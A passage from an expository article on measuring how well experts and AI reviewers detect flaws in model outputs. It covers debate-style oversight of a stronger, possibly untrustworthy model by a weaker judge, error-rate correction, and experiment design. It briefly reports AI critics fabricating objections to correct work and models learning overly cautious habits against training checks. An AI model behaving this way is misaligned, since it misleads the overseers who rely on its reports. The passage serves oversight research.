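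A developer can adjust the balance by telling the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or to share as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues report that giving a GPT-5 model access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Changing the reporting threshold alone could not have done both, and the reviewer was partly checking its own suspicions before it reported them.

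The company has the opposite priority for the automatic checks used to train a model to write code. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, since no programmer has to read them. The post warns that a model trained too hard against such a check may learn overly cautious or stylised habits.

The figures on how programmers responded are OpenAI's own.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
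|---|---|
| Changes written entirely by its Codex system that received a comment | 36% |
| Comments on those changes that led the author to alter the code | 46% |
| Comments on changes written by people that led to an alteration | 53% |
| Comments overall that led to an alteration | 52.7% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

A code change doesn't prove that the comment was right, since a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, and the code's authors often had Codex make the change. An ignored comment may still have been right. The positive reactions come only from people who chose to react. None of these measures includes unreported bugs, which the company chose to tolerate. OpenAI says that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix, but gives no number. Trębacz also warned that some people had begun to treat a clean review as proof that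 the code was safe, which would make the unreported bugs more harmful.

### A critic and a judge

When the checker is also a model, researchers can measure both it and the model that looks for flaws against known answers. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model also played a critic, which was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model acted as judge. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the first argument. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

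The table shows the judges' errors as shares of all cases. The last two columns show the critic's detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published percentages.

| Strong model and judge | Judge endorsed a wrong answer, without → with critic | Judge rejected a correct answer, without → with critic | Wrong answers the critic disputed | Correct answers the critic disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
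| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 63% | 16% |

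In all five pairings, the judges made most of their mistakes by endorsing wrong answers. The critics reduced these mistakes in the first three pairings without leading the judges to reject more correct work. The critics erred in the same direction, endorsing a wrong answer in 7–20% of all cases and fabricating an objection to a correct one in 1–11%. Fabrications were rarer on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because a puzzle's worked examples quickly expose a false rule, while a critic can easily write a plausible but mistaken account of what a program does.

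The team gives two conditions for the critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of summarising it. Neither condition held in the fourth and fifth pairings. In the correct verdicts the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time when it had the critic's opinion. Claude Opus alone classified these verdicts, and nobody compared its classifications with human judgments, but the drop is large. The conditions rest on five pairings, so they are little more than a plausible hypothesis, as the team says.

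Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. One objection and one check seem to be enough, at least for tasks like these.

The helpful critics and the judges who listened to them were also about equally accurate, within three points of each other on the study's main score. A developer who cared only about accuracy could have used the critic's verdict and skipped the judge. The judge is still useful because the critic is the stronger model whose work the developer is trying to supervise, and it may not be trustworthy.

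### When the checker is good enough

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot with 100 olympiad mathematics problems in which the weakest reviewer did not reject correct work most often. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of the problems. One of three reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and Flash-Lite revised the rejected solutions.

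| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, accepted nearly everything and changed no final answer, while doubling the cost. The model reviewing its own work rejected 35% of the correct answers. It was readier to object than gpt-oss-20b and worse at telling right from wrong, with a d′ of about 1.45 against about 2.2. The 2.2 figure rests on a single false alarm, though, and the final difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance.

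The first model, when it revised, served as a crude check on the reviewer. It left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged and spoiled the other 3. Had it spoiled all 18, it would have finished below its original 52. An incompetent reviewer can therefore look harmless because the revising model doesn't act on most of its wrong rejections. This is a poor safeguard, since another model may act on more of them.

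A checker who does better than chance may still do harm. If the checker of the invented panel upheld 60% of the true objections and 40% of the false ones, the reviewer and checker together would catch 42% of the flaws and reject 8% of the correct outputs. The d′ would fall from 1.37 to 1.20. The check would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which is hardly true when the missed flaw is a tripled dose.

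To be good enough, a checker therefore mostly needs access to something the hunter's argument doesn't supply, such as a test or a reference work. Experts may also find checking easier than hunting, as the specialists in *DeepFact* seemed to when they had a verdict and a challenge to choose between. A second pharmacist adds little by reading the first one's objection and finding it convincing, but she makes a separate judgment if she looks up the dose before reading the objection. If she has time for only a few answers, she should start with the disputed ones.

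## What the instruction does to reference labels, and how to test it

When nobody checks an expert's objections, the instruction she was given affects every error rate, reward model and AI reviewer's score that a developer bases on her labels.

### Two error rates for one model

Suppose a model writes 1,000 medical answers, 100 of which contain an error. One group of experts labels the answers under a holistic instruction and another under a flaw-seeking one, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the invented panels.

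| | Holistic (40% and 5%) | Flaw-seeking (70% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers labeled flawed, of 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Correct answers labeled flawed, of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Measured error rate | 8.5% | 25% |
| "Flawed" labels that are right | 47% | 28% |
| All labels that are right | 89.5% | 79% |

The true error rate is 10%, but the flaw-seeking labels give a rate two and a half times as high. The holistic labels come close to the true rate only because the 45 false alarms offset most of the 60 missed flaws. For a model that gets 40% of its answers wrong, the holistic labels would give an error rate of 19% and the flaw-seeking labels exactly 40%.

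*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for AI judges. Restated in terms of flaws, the rule is that a reviewer with detection rate H and false-alarm rate F will measure too high an error rate when the true rate is below F / (1 − H + F), and too low a rate when it is above. This threshold is 7.7% for the holistic experts and 40% for the flaw-seeking ones.

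A measured rate can be close to the truth even when the labels behind it are poor. If the developer scores AI reviewers by how often they agree with the holistic labels, a reviewer that flags exactly the 100 flawed answers scores 89.5%, while one that passes every answer scores 91.5%. With the flaw-seeking labels, the perfect reviewer scores higher, but only by 79% to 75%. Scoring by detection rate minus false-alarm rate would put the perfect reviewer ahead under both sets of labels, but its score would still be far too low.

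### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978. If p is the true share of flawed outputs, the measured rate is

measured rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the form in which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to AI judges:

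p = (measured rate − F) / (H − F)

This is (25% − 20%) / (70% − 20%) = 10% for the flaw-seeking experts and (8.5% − 5%) / (40% − 5%) = 10% for the holistic experts.

The correction works only with the error rates of these reviewers, under this instruction, on this kind of output. If the developer corrected the flaw-seeking experts' 25% with the holistic experts' rates, the result would be 57%. Correcting the holistic experts' 8.5% with the flaw-seeking experts' rates would give −23%. Anyone who rewrites the instruction therefore has to measure H and F again.

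Measuring them requires a calibration set, a sample of outputs whose true labels the developer has established more carefully. The sample must include outputs that reviewers passed. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues mostly left these out.

A small calibration set gives a very uncertain result. With 100 flawed and 100 correct outputs, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 points either side of the flaw-seeking experts' corrected 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the model's answers are correct. Using 20 flawed and 180 correct outputs would narrow the interval to about 12 points either side. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of uneven split after a small pilot. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration items bring the whole interval under 10 points, but the corrected accuracy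 there is 0%, so the interval has only one side.

With the even split, the holistic experts' corrected rate would also be uncertain by about 12 points either way, while their uncorrected 8.5% is only 1.5 points off. The correction sometimes makes an estimate worse, and a developer can't know in advance when it will. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites epidemiological work with the same finding. The risk grows as H and F get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

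Researchers have run into limits when using the correction on AI judges. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was based on three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. The same paper warns against mixing units, because its detection rate was for patterns of defects while its measured rate was for individual turns in a conversation. The same confusion can arise when experts list errors, since the share of errors they catch is not the share of flawed outputs they catch.

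The correction also fixes only the total. It doesn't identify which 70 of the 250 answers labeled "flawed" really are flawed, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to train a reward model on the labels.

### When one model's style draws more objections

Developers often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact error rate. If experts treated both models alike, their mistakes would shrink the measured gap between the models without reversing it. But experts may object more often to correct answers from a model that writes in an unfamiliar or blunt style.

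Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 5%. Suppose also that flaw-seeking experts catch 70% of each model's errors, but object to 20% of A's correct answers and 30% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Measured error rate | 25% | 32% |
| Corrected with A's false-alarm rate | 10% | 24% |
| Corrected with each model's own rate | 10% | 5% |

The better model looks worse, and correcting both models with A's rates widens the gap. B's style adds 9.5 points of false objections to its measured rate, and the correction divides by H − F, which is 0.5, so those 9.5 points become 19.

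A flaw-seeking instruction probably makes this problem worse. In a signal detection model, extra suspicion that raises a flaw-seeking reviewer's false alarm rate from 20% to 30% would raise a holistic reviewer's from 5% to only about 9%, because fewer correct outputs lie close to the holistic reviewer's higher threshold. This assumes that the style adds the same suspicion under both instructions, which nobody has tested.

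Fiedler found a case in which an AI judge reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, that had answered biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong answers when Gemma had written them. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

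Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the accuracy of a carefully labeled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's labels only to refine it. For biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still produced a confident, false estimate of an 8.9-point gap. A developer comparing two models therefore needs calibration outputs from both. Hiding which model wrote each answer is easy and removes bias about the models' names, but reviewers can still react to the style.

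### The nearest experiments

This arithmetic depends on H and F under each instruction, and we don't have those numbers for expert reviewers of model outputs. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned such experts to a flaw-seeking or a holistic instruction. The code-review experiments by Braz and colleagues came close to such a test for detection, but they included no correct code.

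The most similar randomised experiment used people without special training. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 online participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers to general questions. GPT-3.5 had written a genuine version of each answer, one with minor fabrications and one with major ones. Each participant saw six answers of each kind and never saw the same question twice. About half of the participants saw a tag on every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

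The tag raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%. The average rating of genuine answers barely changed, at 3.98 out of 5 without the tag and 4.00 with it. Participants therefore seem to have become better at telling fabricated answers from genuine ones, whereas the general warnings about false news made people doubt true headlines too. But a stable average could hide a few more false alarms if other participants became more confident. "Unsure" also counted as a miss, so some of the gain may come from participants who already had doubts and became more willing to state them. The tag only set participants' expectations, and they had no instruction to search for errors.

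Recchia and colleagues' work on medical questions offers a hint about experts. Clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to 319 exam questions, chosen so that the model got only about 20% right. From question 150 on, the team told them about this low accuracy. The one clinician who reviewed every answer agreed with the model 69% of the time before being told and 58% after, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The nine doctors who shared the second review agreed with the model 54% of the time both before and after. Everyone was told at the same point, so practice or a change in the questions could explain the first clinician's shift.

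Only tests of AI reviewers have compared the two wordings directly. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, asked 12 models either to "detect errors in the response" or to "evaluate whether the response is valid", with the same definition of an error. Detection was 16.9% higher on average with the first wording, but the effect varied widely between models and was small for the strongest ones. Putting the "error" option first in the list of answers had an effect at least as large, so an experiment with people should vary the order of the options too.

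### An experiment with experts

An experiment could use six groups. One gets the holistic instruction, four get it with a different component added for each group, and the last gets all four components. For the ear-infection answer and others like it, the instructions might read as follows.

| Group | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Holistic | "Read the answer and judge whether it is good advice to this parent." |
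| What to look for | Adds "Check every drug, dose and interval against a reference work." |
| What to assume | Adds "Assume that the answer contains at least one error." |
| What to report | Adds "List each error and quote the words that contain it." |
| What role to play | Adds "Act as a pharmacist auditing a prescription." |
| All four | Adds all of these sentences. |

A cheaper design would switch each component on or off independently, making 16 versions of the instruction, so that every reviewer contributes to the estimate for every component. *Bias in the Loop* crossed three factors in this way. However, the effect of one component may depend on another, and this design has much less power to detect such combinations. In the audit experiment, for example, a prompt about a red flag helped only when the assessed risk of fraud was high.

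Every group should end each review with a verdict of flawed or correct, a confidence rating, and one sentence giving the main reason. The sentence lets someone who doesn't know the reviewer's group check whether an objection identifies the real flaw. Reviewers who list errors should also mark the most serious one, and only that one should count, because a longer list is more likely to include the real flaw by chance. Reviewers should write the sentence even when they pass an output, because if objecting takes more work than passing, the experiment partly measures how much reviewers dislike the work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports, and those who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures.

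Each output should have a flawed and a correct version that differ only in the flaw, and each reviewer should see only one of them, so that the topic or the writing can't explain a difference in objections. All groups need the same time per output and the same reference works. Otherwise a flaw-seeking instruction could produce better results just by making reviewers work longer, which a developer could also achieve by paying for more time. The software should still record how reviewers spend their time, since an instruction might help by making them read more carefully in the same number of minutes.

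A computer should assign reviewers to groups at random, separately for each specialty and level of experience. The researchers should also report how many people in each group quit after reading their instruction, which Braz and colleagues did not do.

### Why reviewers should not go back to a holistic instruction

If every expert works under both instructions, each person serves as her own comparison, so strict reviewers no longer distort the result. But a pharmacist who has spent an hour checking doses will keep noticing them after the instruction changes.

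Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of flaws under a holistic instruction and 70% under a flaw-seeking one, but that those who start with the flaw-seeking instruction still catch 60% when they switch to the holistic one. If half the reviewers take the instructions in each order, the average is 50% for holistic review and 70% for flaw-seeking. The measured gain would be 20 points, when the real one is 30. Alternating the order cancels ordinary practice and fatigue effects, but not an influence that runs mainly in one direction.

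Starting with the holistic instruction does less damage. All reviewers could label a short batch under it, and then a random half would switch to flaw-seeking while the rest carried on. The first batch shows how strict each reviewer is, and the reviewers who don't switch show how much people change with practice alone. Recchia and colleagues had no such group, which is why the clinician's shift is hard to interpret.

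### How many judgments it takes

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 55% rate takes 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 judgments of flawed outputs in each group. Distinguishing a 5% false alarm rate from a 10% rate takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 judgments of correct outputs in each group. The second comparison takes more judgments because the difference is only a third as large. A study that plans only for detection will probably find no significant rise in false alarms, as Hobson and colleagues did, even if there is one.

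These figures treat every judgment as independent. Twenty judgments by one strict reviewer tell us less than one judgment each from twenty people. If r is the correlation between two judgments by the same reviewer, and each reviewer makes k of them, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1) × r. For an r of 0.1, which is an assumption, the requirement for false alarms becomes:

| Correct outputs per reviewer | Multiply by | Judgments per group | Reviewers per group |
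|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 820 | 82 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,250 | 63 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 2,115 | 53 |

Each group needs at least 43 reviewers, however many outputs each person reviews. *Bias in the Loop* used a multiplier of 1.25, taken from earlier work by non-experts on the same material. Expert reviewers might need a larger one, since the professional translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues differed widely in strictness. A pilot would show how large the multiplier should be.

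If each group had 63 reviewers, and each reviewer judged 20 correct and 8 flawed outputs at ten minutes per output, two groups would take about 590 hours of expert time and six groups about 1,760. A developer on a small budget could run only the holistic group and the group with all four components, to learn whether the whole instruction works before investigating why.

Even this experiment might not show whether reviewers got better at telling good work from bad. A hit rate of 40% with a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a d′ of 1.39, and rates of 55% and 10% give a d′ of 1.41. A lower threshold alone would therefore produce almost exactly the two differences that the sample sizes allow for. Detecting a gain of 0.3 in d′, close to the one estimated for Hobson's auditors, would take roughly 900 independent judgments of each kind of output in each group.

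### Analysing the verdicts

A mixed-effects probit model can estimate the change in threshold and the change in sensitivity together. "Probit" means that the model works on the scale of z-scores from which researchers calculate d′ and c. With two groups, the chance that a reviewer objects to an output is

Φ(a + b × instruction + d × flaw + g × instruction × flaw + reviewer terms + output terms)

Here Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion, "instruction" is 1 for the flaw-seeking group and 0 for the holistic group, and "flaw" is +½ for a flawed output and −½ for a correct one. With this coding, d is the holistic group's d′ and a is the negative of its threshold. The coefficient b is how far the flaw-seeking instruction lowers the threshold, and g is how much it changes d′. For the invented panels, b is 0.79 and g is −0.03, so the instruction made reviewers much more willing to object but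 no better at telling flawed outputs from correct ones.

The "mixed effects" are the reviewer and output terms. They allow some reviewers to be stricter or more skilled than others, some answers to look more suspicious, and some flaws to be harder to see. If researchers leave these terms out, they treat repeated judgments by one person as independent, and chance differences look significant.

An ordinal version of the model uses the confidence ratings and doesn't assume equal widths. Experts' ratings can support this kind of analysis, since *EduPanel* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 calculated from its experts' agreement ratings. A separate model, fitted to the flawed outputs alone, should count an objection as a hit only if the reviewer's sentence names the real flaw.

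### Where the outputs come from

The experiment needs outputs whose flaws someone has already located. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws for research on supervising strong models. Some of its five collections contain seeded flaws, and others contain mistakes that models made on their own. ReaLMistake, by Kamoi and colleagues, contains only the second kind.

| Collection | How the flaws arose | What experts recorded |
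|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions | A description of each mistake |
| CELS | Models argued for the right and the wrong answer in law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | A verdict on every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Specialists revised GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers to hard science questions | The step with the first error |
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers checked them | The step with the error |
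| Python650 | GPT-4 put bugs into working programs | Faults in arguments about each program |
| ReaLMistake | GPT-4's and Llama 2's own mistakes in three writing and checking tasks | A verdict, the type of error and an explanation |

GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the best fit for an experiment on subtle flaws. The team asked its specialists, most with a PhD, for errors that could mislead even people with some training in the field. The solutions also have numbered steps, which makes scoring by location easy.

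ReaLMistake has more natural mistakes but would make a poor test on its own. Depending on the task, 62% to 81% of its responses contain an error, so only about 250 of the 900 are correct. Experts whom Kamoi's team tested on a sample caught 82% to 100% of the errors, which leaves little room for any instruction to improve detection. The responses also come from 2023 models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models.

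Kamoi and colleagues reject artificial mistakes because these can't show how well a detector works in realistic settings. Mahmud's results on hardware designs partly support this view, since AI reviewers missed three times as many real bugs as artificial ones. Researchers also decide how hard a planted error is to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 planted errors were so basic that models found them too easily, and the better ones came from deleting information that a careful reader should notice is missing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system caught more planted errors as they became more blatant. An instruction could therefore look useful or useless depending on how subtle the researchers made the errors.

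Seeded flaws can also make the instruction look more effective than it is. If the same person plants wrong doses and writes "check every dose", the instruction tells reviewers which flaws to look for. Alharbi's test of AI reviewers has this weakness. Someone who hasn't seen the flaws should write the instructions, working from a list of the model's common mistakes.

Developers can guard against these problems by testing with both seeded and natural flaws and reporting the results separately. For a seeded flaw, an expert inserts an error into a correct output. For a natural flaw, an expert repairs a model's mistake with as few changes as possible, and the repaired text becomes the correct version. Every version should get a few harmless edits so that reviewers can't spot a flaw by a change in style. If an instruction helps with seeded flaws but not natural ones, developers should trust the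 result for natural flaws.

Separate experts then need to confirm that each flaw is real. *Tampered ML* (2026) has a good procedure for this. Its reviewers see an original experiment design and a tampered one side by side, choose the sounder one, and only then learn what the flaw is and judge whether it is fair and consequential. Some cases will remain doubtful even when the experts are careful. In the surgery part of CELS, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one of the two objected to another 479. Outputs without an agreed label don't belong in the experiment.

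Unrecorded flaws are a greater danger. If 10% of the supposedly correct outputs contained one, the holistic group's false-alarm rate would appear to be 8.5% instead of 5%, and the flaw-seeking group's 25% instead of 20%, by the same arithmetic that distorted the model's error rate. Experts who don't know which group raised an objection should therefore check every objection to a "correct" output, and relabel the output for all groups if the objection is right.
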